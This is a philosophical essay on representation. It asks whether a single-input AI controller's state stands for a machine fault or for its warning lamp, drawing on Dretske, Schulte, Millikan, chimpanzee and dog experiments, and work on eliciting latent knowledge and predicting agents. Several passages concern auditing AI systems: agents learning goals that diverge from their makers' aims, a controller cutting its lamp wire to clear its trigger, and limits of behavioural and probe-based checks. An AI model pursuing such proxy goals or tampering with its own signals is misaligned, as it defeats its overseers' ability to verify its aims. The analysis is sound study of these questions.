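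This test doesn't work with a single thermometer. Its owner could put it in the same bath twice and see whether the reading changes, but would need some other reason to think that the temperature had stayed the same. Even then, a thermometer that always read too high would pass, like the biased gauge. The test doesn't work with the inspector's million lamps either, because each is attached to a different machine, so a lit lamp and a dark one may both be right.

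Chang's problem of how we can know the temperature arises only if there is a temperature to know. It also doesn't show that people with doubtful thermometers were thinking only about mercury. De Luc could conclude that his mercury thermometer read 1.4 degrees too low, which would make no sense if "temperature" meant "what the mercury shows". But De Luc could mix water, compare liquids and feel the heat with his hand, while the controller has no comparable way to check its reading.

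### Dretske's bacteria

A fault lights a lamp, the lamp puts a voltage on a wire, and the voltage activates a state in the controller. Philosophers call the more remote causes in such a chain *distal* and the nearer ones *proximal*. The *distality problem* is to explain why a state should represent a distal cause rather than a proximal one.

Fred Dretske approached this in *Misrepresentation* (1986) by asking how a state could be mistaken. In an example that Feser (2010) recounts, a broken doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button. We take the ring to mean that somebody has, because the doorbell's job is to signal that. People gave the doorbell this job, so Dretske looked for cases in nature where an organism's needs might give a state its job.

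Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downward as well as north, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the surface, where the oxygen would harm them. Suppose someone holds a magnet over the water and the bacteria swim up. They have made a mistake if the magnets' alignment stands for the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if it stands for the direction of the local magnetic field, which now points up.

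Dretske accepted that nothing decides between these descriptions. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, quotes Dretske's conclusion that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level". The same would be true of the lamp controller. When damp lights the lamp, the controller is wrong if its state stands for the fault and right if its state stands for the lamp.

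Dretske then added a second way of detecting the same thing. Let F be the distal thing, S₁ and S₂ two stimuli that it produces, and R the internal state. Either stimulus can turn on R without the other:

F → S₁ → R and F → S₂ → R.

R can't stand for S₁ alone or S₂ alone, because either one turns it on equally well. The two routes have only F in common, so F seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary. The routes can belong to different senses, like sight and hearing, or to one sense that uses two signs of F.

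But R might stand for "S₁ or S₂". If the controller also has a microphone, and either a lit lamp or a rattle turns its state on, then "lit lamp or rattle" fits the state at least as well as "fault" does.

Dretske replied that some animals can learn new cues. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognizes rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can later learn to recognize them by smell. At first, "sight or sound" describes everything that turns on the rat's snake state. Once the rat learns the smell, that description is incomplete, and learning another cue would make "sight, sound or smell" incomplete too. So if the state has stood for the same thing all along, it can stand for a snake but not for any fixed list of stimuli.

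Garson thinks Dretske slipped by talking as if the rat's state had two contents, a list that changes and a snake that doesn't. On Garson's version, the content depends on what the rat's detection mechanism is for. The mechanism is for responding to whatever stimuli the rat's learning connects to the state, rather than to any particular list, so the list is never the content, even at a single moment.

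Whether a state that can pick up new cues stands for the cause or the reading depends largely on how it learns them. Suppose the lamp controller learns any sound that tends to accompany a lit lamp. A relay clicks whenever the lamp comes on, and the bearing rattles whenever there is a fault. The controller will learn the click more easily than the rattle, because the click accompanies the lamp even when damp, rather than a fault, has lit it. It can keep adding cues, but they will all be cues to the lamp. A rat that survives a snakebite can learn which cues really go with snakes. The controller would need similar feedback about faults, and that would be a second source of information.

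In the strict single-channel case, the controller never reaches this stage, because its only cue is the voltage from the lamp. Garson's version may allow an exception for a system that has lost its other channels or not yet used them. A rat that has seen snakes but never heard or smelled them still has the mechanism that evolved in rats that could do all three. Likewise, a controller running a program developed for machines with microphones might have a state that stands for the fault, even though it has only the lamp.

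### Counting channels and comparing probabilities

The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to explain representation without appealing to learning. In his theory, a representation must depend on at least two channels at once, and it represents the single event that is most probable when the representation occurs. His example is a simple creature called Squint, which has two light sensors and moves forward only when both fire. The sensors sometimes fire in the dark, but if each did so independently one time in a hundred, both would fire together only one time in ten thousand.

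Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, objects that someone deaf in one ear can still hear a trumpet solo and describe it. If two ears were necessary, the listener's state could not be about the trumpet. Lloyd could count the many nerve fibers from the working ear as separate channels, but those fibers all respond to the eardrum, so the listener would be hearing its vibrations rather than a trumpet.

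Aizawa also points out that the nearer event is usually the more probable one. A lamp in front of Squint can set off its sensors only if its light reaches them. So when both sensors fire, it is at least as likely that light has reached them from that spot as that a lamp is there.

The ordinary lamps in the factory show the same thing. The controller's state comes on exactly when the lamp does, so

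P(lamp on | state) = 1, but P(fault | state) = 0.67.

Other theories ask which event makes the state most likely. They also favor the lamp, since

P(state | lamp on) = 1, but P(state | fault) = 0.90.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories based only on such probabilities tend to choose causes that are too close to the state. They also think that probabilities are the wrong kind of evidence. In one of their examples, a predator avoids both bees and droneflies, which are harmless but look like bees. If 40% of these insects are bees, 60% are droneflies, and each kind sets off the predator's alarm with probability 0.6, then droneflies cause 60% of its alarms. Artiga and Sebastián say that the alarm still represents bees, because the danger from bees explains why the predator doesn't eat what it sees. They add that we shouldn't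 be able to change what an animal's state represents just by killing some bees.

By the same reasoning, the controller's state would not start to stand for damp just because damp lit more lamps than faults did during a wet winter. If the state stands for the fault, the reason must be something other than how often the state and the fault occur together.

### Constancy within one sense

People and animals can often keep track of an object while the signals from it change. A sheet of paper looks white indoors and outdoors, although it sends far more light to the eye outdoors. Psychologists call this *perceptual constancy*. It can work within a single sense, so a system with one camera might represent more than its images.

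Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, used constancy to repair the philosopher Karen Neander's theory that a state represents whatever its mechanism has the function of responding to. Neander's main example is a toad that snaps at worms. T5(2) cells in its brain respond to small, elongated objects moving lengthwise. But the toad responds to worms by responding to patterns of light, so the mechanism seems to have both functions, and the cells could represent either the worm or the light.

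Neander tried to rule out the nearer causes by checking which cause carries information about the other. On her account, the cells represent the worm because the image in the toad's eye carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. By the same rule, the controller's state would stand for the fault, because the lamp carries information about the fault, but the fault doesn't carry information about the lamp.

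Schulte objected that the rule can pick out too remote a cause. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads had evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium, the rule would imply that the toad's cells represent potassium, since the red color carries information about it. Neander herself thinks such states represent visible features of objects, such as size and shape, not hidden ones.

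Schulte's alternative starts from how the toad's image of a worm changes with distance. An object 1 cm high covers 2° of the toad's field of view when far away and 32° when very close, but the same cells respond. Whenever these cells helped the toad's ancestors catch a worm, the worm was present, but the pattern of light varied. Schulte therefore concluded that the cells represent the worm, or at least something small and elongated that moves like one.

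The list "a 2° image, or a 3° image, or a 4° image" would also cover every case. To exclude such lists, Schulte added that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like a list. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearer one. In the potassium example, the toad's cells would therefore represent the red speck.

Under this last rule, the controller's state would stand for the lamp, because "the machine has a fault" and "the lamp is lit" are equally simple and the lamp is nearer. The controller also lacks constancy, because a fault that lights the lamp always produces the same signal. A program with a camera might do better, because if it recognized a bent shaft from many distances and in many kinds of light, no single image would be the usual cause of its internal state.

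Garson replied that Dretske had already described how many different inputs can produce one internal state, and that constancy is only one way this happens. A state that responds to the sight, sound or touch of a snake is also produced by many inputs, and Garson sees no reason to exclude it. He also considers the rule against lists ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to exclude an unwanted answer, whereas Dretske points to a real ability to learn new cues. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) rejected these criticisms and criticized the Dretskean alternative.

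Neither version gives the controller with one on/off lamp a state that stands for the fault. A state also doesn't stand for the fault just because many inputs produce it. If the controller read a gauge and stopped the machine at any reading above 30, then 31, 35 and 50 would all have the same effect, but we could describe what they have in common as "a reading above 30" without mentioning wear.

### A nearer cause that fits just as well

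Balthazar argues in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that even an impressive case of constancy can have a nearer cause that fits equally well. He imagines two surfaces that fill someone's view, a white one that reflects all the light that reaches it and a gray one that reflects half.

| Light on white surface | Light on gray surface | Light reaching the eye from white | Light reaching the eye from gray | Surface that looks white |
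|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | White |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | White |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | Gray |

The viewer's visual system treats the brightest patch in view as white. When the light dims evenly, as in the second row, the white surface still looks white, although the eye receives half as much light from it. This effect is called constancy. In the third row, the light is uneven, and the gray surface looks white.

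When the viewer correctly sees a surface as white, the surface is white and its patch of light is the brightest in view. Both were true whenever this way of seeing helped the viewer's ancestors. Balthazar concludes that constancy doesn't show that the viewer's state represents the white surface rather than the brightest patch.

Schulte could answer that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest patch in view, which is a relation between patches. Balthazar replies that the color of many objects also depends on relations, because an electron in the surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between two energy levels. Philosophers disagree about what makes one property more natural than another, so this reply may not persuade everyone. But it means defenders of constancy need an account of naturalness before they can use it to choose between the surface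 and the light.

Repeated looks at the lamp raise the same issue. Suppose a controller looks ten times while the fault stays the same, and stops the machine if the lamp was lit on at least six of those looks. 386 different patterns of "on" and "off" would activate the controller's internal state, so no single pattern is the usual cause. But in all 386, the lamp was on for most of the looks.

We can always find a nearer cause of this kind. Everything a system learns about the world reaches it through its inputs, so some property of its past and present inputs will always match its state. That property may be very complicated, which may be a good reason to prefer the distal cause, but this reason doesn't apply to the case with one lamp, where the property is simple.

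Balthazar also describes a case closer to the controller's. Suppose an animal has color constancy, meaning it can recognize a color in any light, but its ancestors never used this ability because their light never changed. The color always produced the same signal, so the color and the signal were both present whenever recognizing the color was useful. Balthazar considers this only a minor problem for Schulte, who could revise his theory or accept that such a state is ambiguous. The problem matters more for the controller, because an unused ability to recognize faults in other ways would not settle what its state stands for.

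### What the state is good for

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who bases content on function, looks at how an organism uses a state rather than what causes it. She distinguishes the mechanism that produces the state from the mechanism that uses it, which she calls the *consumer*. On her account, the state represents whatever had to be present for the consumer to do its job in the past.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, applies this to dragonflies. Certain neurons fire when a small target crosses a dragonfly's view in a particular direction, and its flight muscles then steer it toward the target. This steering serves to catch food, and a pattern of light on the eye can't feed a dragonfly, so the firing must represent the prey, even though the dragonfly detects the prey only by the light.

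This account needs only one channel. The bacteria have only their magnets, but swimming downward helped their ancestors because it took them to water without oxygen. Following the field would not have helped if it had led them to the surface. According to DeLancey's summary of Millikan's view in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnets direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not toward the north. So the bacteria do make a mistake if they swim up when someone holds a magnet over the water.

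Some philosophers would still call the magnets mere detectors, too simple to represent anything. Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many detectors represent things, because treating them as representations helps to explain behavior, guides research and leaves room for error. If he is right, having only one channel doesn't prevent a state from standing for a distal cause.

Millikan's account leaves another ambiguity. The insect that feeds the dragonfly is a mosquito, but it is also small, nutritious and not poisonous, and all of these properties helped the dragonfly. Similarly, if a controller's state stands for something inside the machine, the state might represent a cracked bearing, a dangerous vibration or a machine that is about to break down. Artiga thinks that Millikan's account solves the distality problem but not this one. The auditor could therefore learn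 that the state stands for more than the lamp without learning exactly what it stands for.

### Evidence from the controller's history

To apply the account to the controller, we have to know why its makers kept the program they did. Several of these philosophers allow learning, as well as natural selection, to create functions, and Dretske's 1986 theory relied on functions that come from conditioning. Rewarding a program during training is at least a similar process.

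Suppose three factories train controllers that get only the lamp as input.

| How the makers chose the program | What made it successful | What its state would stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded it for stopping when the lamp was lit | The lit lamp | The lamp |
| Opened the machine after each shutdown and rewarded it for stopping real faults | The fault | The fault |
| Tried many programs and kept those that lost the fewest machines | The fault, or the damage it would have caused | The fault or the damage |

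All three factories could end up with the same program. With ordinary lamps, if it is worth stopping a machine at a 67% chance of a fault but not at 1%, the best rule in every factory is to stop when the lamp is lit. The three controllers would have the same code, inputs and behavior, but their states would stand for different things.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of function-based theories generally accept that two creatures can be physical copies of each other at a given moment and still differ in what their states represent. An auditor would therefore need evidence from outside the controller's present workings, such as records of what the makers rewarded and whether they ever opened a machine. If the makers had lost the records, the state would still stand for one thing rather than another, but nobody could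 tell which by examining the controller alone.

In the strict version of the example, where the makers rewarded the controller by the lamp alone, the records are better evidence that the state stands for the lamp than that it stands for the fault. A shutdown earned the same reward whether a fault or damp had lit the lamp, and the controller lost no reward for missing a fault when the lamp was off. The makers may reply that they built the controller to stop faults and used the lamp only because it was convenient. Their purpose would then give the controller a function, as a doorbell's makers give it one. We would have to decide whether the state gets its content from the makers' purpose or from what the training rewarded, since the two lead to different answers here.

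Old training records may not be enough to show what an internal state stands for now. Some philosophers base functions on recent selection only, because a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors used their forelimbs to fly. If a factory first rewarded its controller for stopping real faults and then retrained it for years on the lamp alone, the controller's state might have stood for the fault at the beginning and the lamp at the end.

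The auditor also can't use the history to predict how the controller will behave. Suppose the makers in the first two factories give their identical controllers the same tools for clearing whatever condition turned on their states. Because the programs are identical, the controllers will do the same thing in the same circumstances. If both cut the wire to the lamp, the first has removed the thing its state stands for, while the second has mistakenly left the fault in place. The auditor could tell from the training records which controller was in error, but could not have used them to predict that either would cut the wire.

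## What behavioural tests can show

An auditor might ignore the controller's history and test how it responds to signals it never received in training. If the lamp is the controller's only input, he can't determine from any such test whether its state represents the fault or the lamp.

### The argument, premise by premise

Write A for the controller's action, which is either to stop the machine or to leave it running.

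1. The fault affects the action only through the lamp, so the causal chain is Z → X → A. Once we know whether the lamp is on, learning about the fault doesn't help us predict the action: P(A | X, Z) = P(A | X).
2. If the state is a measurement, the controller acts on the reading, so its action follows some rule A = g(X).
3. If the state is an abstraction, the controller works out from the reading how probable a fault is, and acts on that probability: A = h(P(fault | X)). Only the reading varies from case to case, so this is also a rule that takes X and gives A.
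4. Any rule that acts on the reading has a twin that acts on the probability of a fault and gives the same actions, and the reverse is also true.
5. The two hypotheses therefore fit the same actions for every reading, and an auditor who can only choose readings and watch actions can't separate them.

An on/off lamp makes this easy to check because it allows only four fixed rules: always stop, never stop, stop when the lamp is lit, and stop when it is dark. The controller stops when the lamp is lit. It could be using the measurement, with the rule "stop if the lamp is on", or an abstraction, with a rule such as "stop if the chance of a fault is above 50%". With ordinary lamps, that chance is 67% when the lamp is lit and 1% when it is dark, so both rules produce the same actions.

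Premise 1 also implies a standard result in information theory, the *data-processing inequality*:

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X).

Here I is mutual information, so the action can't carry more information about the fault than the lamp does. To see why, we can split up the information that the lamp and the action jointly carry about the fault in two ways:

I(Z; X) + I(Z; A | X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).

Premise 1 makes I(Z; A | X) zero, and I(Z; X | A) can't be negative, so I(Z; A) can't exceed I(Z; X). This means the controller's action can't carry more information about the fault than the lamp does. An ordinary lamp carries about 0.27 bits. If the controller always stops when the lamp is lit, its action carries all of that information, and if it stops only half the time, its action carries about 0.11 bits. Nothing inside the controller can raise the amount above 0.27 bits, so an abstraction would not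 let it detect faults that the lamp misses.

Premise 4 can hold for a gauge even if a controller responds differently to two readings that make a fault equally likely. Suppose 31 and 35 are two such readings, and the controller stops at 35 but not at 31. It may still be acting only on the chance of a fault, because it uses its own estimate of that chance, which may be higher at 35. Records of a single gauge are compatible with any assumption about the wear behind each reading, so this behaviour doesn't show that the controller is acting on the reading itself.

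The two hypotheses need not be equally plausible. The auditor may favor one because of the training records, or because it gives a simpler description of the controller, but the controller's response to the lamp gives him no reason to favor either one.

### Lighting the lamp when nothing is wrong

An auditor can separate the lamp from the fault by wiring the lamp of a fault-free machine to a battery. If the controller then stops the machine, the controller seems to have been responding to the lamp all along.

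If a battery lights the lamp on a working machine, both hypotheses predict that the controller will stop the machine. A controller whose state stands for the fault has no information about the battery, so it treats the lit lamp as a sign of a fault. An experienced mechanic would do the same if he were in another room and could see only the lamp, and nobody would conclude that he had no concept of a fault. The opposite test, breaking a machine and removing its bulb, also fails to separate the hypotheses, because the lamp stays dark and the controller leaves the machine running under either one.

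The test starts to work if the auditor also tells the controller that the lamp is broken. Suppose 4% of lamps are stuck on, whether or not their machines are faulty, and these lamps cause most of the false alarms. The overall error rates are the same as before. If the controller stops a machine whenever it thinks a fault is more likely than not, the two hypotheses now make different predictions.

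| What the controller receives | Chance of a fault | If it acts on the lamp | If it acts on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit, no report | 67% | Stops | Stops |
| Lamp lit, report that it has not stuck | 91% | Stops | Stops |
| Lamp lit, report that it has stuck | 10% | Stops | Leaves the machine running |

The report alone carries no information about the fault, because 10% of machines are faulty whether or not their lamps have stuck. But it changes how strongly a lit lamp indicates a fault, so the lamp and the report together carry more information about the fault than the lamp alone. The report is therefore a second channel, and premise 1 no longer holds with the lamp as the only intermediate variable.

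The controller must also be able to use the report. If its makers trained it to ignore stuck lamps, it may have learned the rule "stop if the lamp is lit and the stuck signal is off". This rule is about two readings, so the same argument applies to the pair as to the lamp alone. To rule this out, the auditor needs a report that no rule learned in training covers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a wind gauge. An AI answers questions about the weather using a station's report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Then the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". The AI learns of this, and someone checks its answers against a different station, so it does well only if it is right about the weather itself. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it behaves as well as possible after any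 change in its environment. A robustly capable AI would stop repeating "no wind" and answer from how often the wind usually blows, or from what the temperature and rainfall suggest.

Suppose that 70% of days are windy and that temperature and rainfall don't help predict the wind. Once the gauge jams at "no wind", an AI that repeats its report will be right about the wind on 30% of days, and one that always answers "windy" will be right on 70%. But if the makers had rewarded the AI for matching the report, "no wind" would still be the best answer every day. The jam can therefore tell apart two AIs that gave the same answers while the gauge worked.

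This AI has several advantages over the lamp controller. It has been told about the jam. Otherwise, a single report of "no wind" would give it little reason for doubt, though it might work out the problem from a long record, because ten calm days in a row would happen by chance only about six times in a million if the days were independent. It also has other instruments, without which it could only fall back on the usual 70% chance of wind. Finally, its answers are checked against another station, which gives it its only incentive to be right about the wind rather than the report.

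### What robust behavior requires

The definition of "robustly capable" builds on a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The paper proves that any agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. If the controller adapted this well, it seems the auditor could infer from behaviour alone that the controller had a model of faults and lamps.

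One of their diagrams has the same structure as the lamp example. A hidden label causes some visible features, and a system guesses the label from those features. In the idealized version, the system also knows how its environment has changed.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must act optimally after every *local intervention* (a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, such as forcing the lamp on) and after every random mixture of these interventions. We must know what the agent is trying to achieve, its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The theorem also covers only "almost all" environments. In one exception, a variable changes how widely the agent's payoff varies but never its average, so we can't learn anything about that variable from the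 agent's choices.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches actions. In the lamp example, suppose that stopping a sound machine is as bad as running a faulty one, so the best controller stops whenever the chance of a fault is above 50%. The auditor announces that he will make some change with probability q, and raises q until the controller switches. Any change to the fault happens before the lamp responds.

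| Announced change | State of the lamp | Value of q at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| A battery lights the lamp | Lit | 5.3% |
| A mechanic repairs any fault | Lit | 47.4% |
| A saboteur causes a fault | Dark | 89.4% |

With the battery, for example, the switch comes when

0.10 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.90] = 0.90 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.05],

because a lit lamp is then equally likely to belong to a faulty machine or a sound one. An auditor who doesn't know the 0.10, 0.90 and 0.05 can treat them as unknowns. The three switches give him three equations, and those numbers are the only probabilities that satisfy them. He has learned from an optimal controller what a million glances at the lamps could not tell him.

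Richens and Everitt show that the method still works approximately if the agent is slightly worse than optimal. When the shortfall is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model has what it needs to act well after such changes.

A controller that receives only the lamp can't meet the theorem's conditions. The best response to a lit lamp depends on q, but the controller can't learn q, so it does the same thing whatever the auditor has arranged and will act badly after some changes. A controller with a perfect model of the fault would also fail without information about the battery, so this failure doesn't show that the controller lacks such a model.

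The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent may learn a goal that matches its makers' objective during training but differs from it elsewhere. They use this in their proof that some training strategies can't guarantee an honest agent. The lamp controller's goal is much of what the auditor wants to find out. If that goal were only to match the lamp, the controller's best action would be the same after every announced change, and the theorem would not apply.

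### Predicting behavior in new conditions

An auditor may care less about the controller's model than about what the controller will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

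In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Some patients then start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had without it. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about these patients.

| | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other drug, in both models | 60% | 40% |
| With the other drug, in one model | 80% | 20% |
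| With the other drug, in the alternative model | 40% | 80% |

The models make the same predictions for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, but different predictions about how setting it to that level would affect the rest. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so he can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

He can sometimes rule out a treatment. By the AI's own reckoning, the advantage of A over B in patients taking the other drug must be at least

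P(that blood pressure and A works) + P(that blood pressure and B fails) − 1.

Here the value is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI may believe that B is better. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, the value would be 0.5, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. That requires most patients to have already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the new environment has to resemble the old one. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow down which models it might have.

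Bellot and colleagues prove a stronger limit for cases where an agent knows that something has changed but not how. No amount of evidence from the familiar environment can then rule out any decision by the agent. If the auditor tells the controller only that its lamp is now wired differently, the controller's response will depend on how it assumes the wiring has changed. Information about the new environment, such as how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, can help.

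These limits get worse if the observer isn't sure of the agent's goal. The medical AI may be pursuing its own idea of health rather than the measure its makers recorded. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, he can't rule out any treatment. If he knows that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the makers' measure are also healthy by the AI's, the guaranteed minimum for A over B falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and that for B over A falls from −0.8 to −0.82. The lamp and the fault might be related in the same way, but someone who has seen only lamps can't know how often they agree.

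### Seeing or line of gaze

Psychologists who study animals have a similar dispute. Low-ranking chimpanzees avoid food that a dominant rival can see. They may represent that the rival sees the food, or they may only respond to an unobstructed line between the rival's eyes and the food. A chimpanzee can't observe seeing itself and can learn what a rival sees only from visible cues such as eyes, food and barriers, so some theorists doubt that any behavioural experiment could distinguish the two explanations. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the "logical problem".

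The parallel with the lamp is not exact, because the lamp is an effect of the fault, while an open line of gaze is one of the causes of seeing. But in both cases the hidden variable can affect what the animal or the controller does only through something observable.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected to the experiments on low-ranking chimpanzees with what became known as the "evil eyes hypothesis". Chimpanzees might learn from everyday life that trouble follows when a rival's eyes line up with contested food, and avoid such food without any idea of what the rival sees.

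In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test designed to rule out explanations of this kind, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside, except that one has red rims and the other blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on one pair each, and the chimpanzee can beg for food from either person. It has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it can't have learned how people wearing each pair behave. If it begs from the person who can see, it must have used its own experience.

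Chimpanzees failed an early version of the test, in which people wore buckets with see-through or opaque visors. Eighteen-month-old infants did better in a test with blindfolds. They followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more often if they had themselves worn a trick blindfold they could see through.

Karg and colleagues adapted the infant test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. For eight minutes, an experimenter held a mask in front of each chimpanzee's eyes, so that it could learn whether the mask blocked its view. She then held a mask that looked the same over her own face and turned toward one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the toy she faced in about 60% of trials, whether or not they had been able to see through the first mask. Karg and colleagues suggest that following someone's gaze may be too quick and automatic to reveal what a chimpanzee knows about seeing.

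Their second experiment let 18 chimpanzees steal food from one of two boxes while a competitor sat behind them. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid made of black fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lid was open but not when it was closed, although the competitor still could. If she saw a hand reaching for food, she pulled the food away. The chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance, a difference of between one and two choices in 24 trials. The difference was statistically significant, and the preference disappeared in a control condition with a transparent lid and no competitor in the room. The chimpanzees did not improve over the trials, so they probably did not learn the right choice from the food they won.

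Sober's test suggests another check. If only some chimpanzees represent what the competitor sees, those who do well with one kind of lid should tend to do well with another. Karg and colleagues also tested the same 18 chimpanzees with a transparent lid in place of the screen. Ten scored above 50% with the transparent lid, and ten with the screen. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 5.6 to score above 50% with both, and six did. This provides no evidence of a shared hidden cause, but the preference is so small that the check could easily miss one.

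Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first saw a fabric barrier up close. It was see-through at that distance for 24 of them and opaque for the other 23. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man saw someone hide an object in a box and then went behind a barrier that looked like the one they had seen. While he was behind it, the object moved to a second box and then left the scene. When he came back and reached between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

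Apes that had found the barrier opaque spent more of their time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. The other group showed no preference. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But it comes from only 30 of the 47 apes, because 17 looked at neither box. The groups also did not differ in which box they looked at first.

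Dogs have not passed such a test. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one blocked by a transparent screen and the other by an opaque one. In a gaze-following experiment with 32 dogs, 23 went first to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to watch the experimenter themselves, so most seemed to remember which was which. But what the experimenter could see through the tunnels affected neither whether these dogs followed her gaze nor which piece of forbidden food the other 60 dogs stole first. The dogs may be unable to apply their own experience to someone else, or they may have had too little reason to do so, since they could usually eat both pieces.

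### Whether a new cue settles the matter

The experiments with apes are evidence against some simple explanations. Kano's apes all watched the same video, so a rule about what the man did on screen can't explain why the two groups looked in different places. The rule "people search where they last saw something" can explain it only if the ape has some way of telling what the man saw. Karg's chimpanzees could not see through either closed lid when they chose a box, so their small preference, if it is real, depended on something they could not see at that moment.

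A more abstract rule can still explain both results. While learning about the barrier, an ape might learn only whether it blocks a line of sight, then apply a familiar rule about people whose line of sight is open or blocked. Both Karg and colleagues and Kano and colleagues accept that their experiments don't exclude this. Tests with the new cue can show whether an ape knows what lids and barriers do to a line of sight or just reacts to their looks, but they can't show whether an ape with that knowledge also represents seeing.

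To test whether chimpanzees represent seeing or only line of gaze, an experimenter needs a case where one occurs without the other. Kano and colleagues cite a mirror experiment, in which someone can see a chimpanzee without looking straight at it, as evidence that chimpanzees represent more than line of gaze. A skeptic could reply that the chimpanzees have a rule for lines of gaze that bend at mirrors. But the more cases of seeing the rule covers, the harder it is to say how following it differs from knowing what people see, except that the rule leaves out their inner experience.

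Some psychologists propose a possibility between the two, that apes keep track of where a person last encountered an object without representing the person's beliefs in full. Experimenters can test this, because such an ape would pass the barrier test but should fail a test in which the person is mistaken about what the object is rather than where it is.

### Finding a representation or creating one

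Suppose the auditor gives a test of this kind to the lamp controller, which has never received a report about its lamp. He tells it that the lamp has stuck, and it leaves the machine running. That still doesn't show that the controller's state represented the fault before he told it.

If the controller learns during the test, the test may have changed what its state stands for. Someone who has always treated a lamp as a signal to press a button may start thinking about faults when he hears that the lamp can be wrong. Experimenters can reduce this risk by giving the subject nothing to learn from. Kano and colleagues did this by giving their apes juice no matter where the apes looked.

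The auditor could also prevent the controller's program from changing. Its response to the report would then be fixed in advance, but it might be correct only by luck. If the input for reports carried no signal in training, training did not adjust how the program responds to it. If these unadjusted connections were as likely to prevent a shutdown as not, half of all such controllers would pass. To make a lucky pass less likely, the auditor could try ten different reports, for example that the bulb is dead, or that the wires are swapped so that a dark lamp now indicates a fault. If the controller had an even chance of getting each one right by luck, its chance of passing all ten would be only about one in a thousand.

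A controller that really understood all ten reports would have to know something about lamps, wires and faults, and it could not have learned this from a lamp that only goes on and off. The test would then be good evidence that the controller had other information before the auditor arrived, perhaps from written descriptions of machines, and so was not a strict single-channel system.

Even so, the controller might not use that information on an ordinary day, when no report arrives. It could use a simple rule about the lamp to decide when to stop the machine, and work out the chance of a fault only when a report arrives. Another controller might work out that chance every time. Both could pass all ten tests and act identically on every other day. Similarly, a chimpanzee might use its own experience to work out what a person can see through a strange lid, but still rely on a simple rule about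 eyes and food when it meets a dominant rival in the forest.

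## What tests of a system's internals can show

Examining a system's internals can answer some questions that its behavior leaves open. Two controllers could pass every test in the previous section and act identically afterward, even though one calculates the chance of a fault every day and the other does so only when a report arrives. An auditor with access to their internals could tell them apart by disabling the part that calculates the chance and seeing which controller still stops machines on an ordinary day.

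The controller that has only ever had a lamp is a harder case. Its internal state, H, only adds a link to the previous section's chain:

Z → X → H → A.

The auditor can now see H, but the fault still affects it only through the lamp.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's *activations*, the numbers that its internal units take on when it processes an input. They run the network on many labelled inputs, record the activations h, and look for weights w and a constant c such that

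w · h + c

is positive for inputs with the label and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label in a form that a simple classifier can use.

Suppose the auditor wants to train one probe for "lamp on" and another for "fault". His only evidence of faults is the lamps, so he labels a machine faulty when its lamp is lit. The two sets of training data are then the same, so both probes end up with the same weights.

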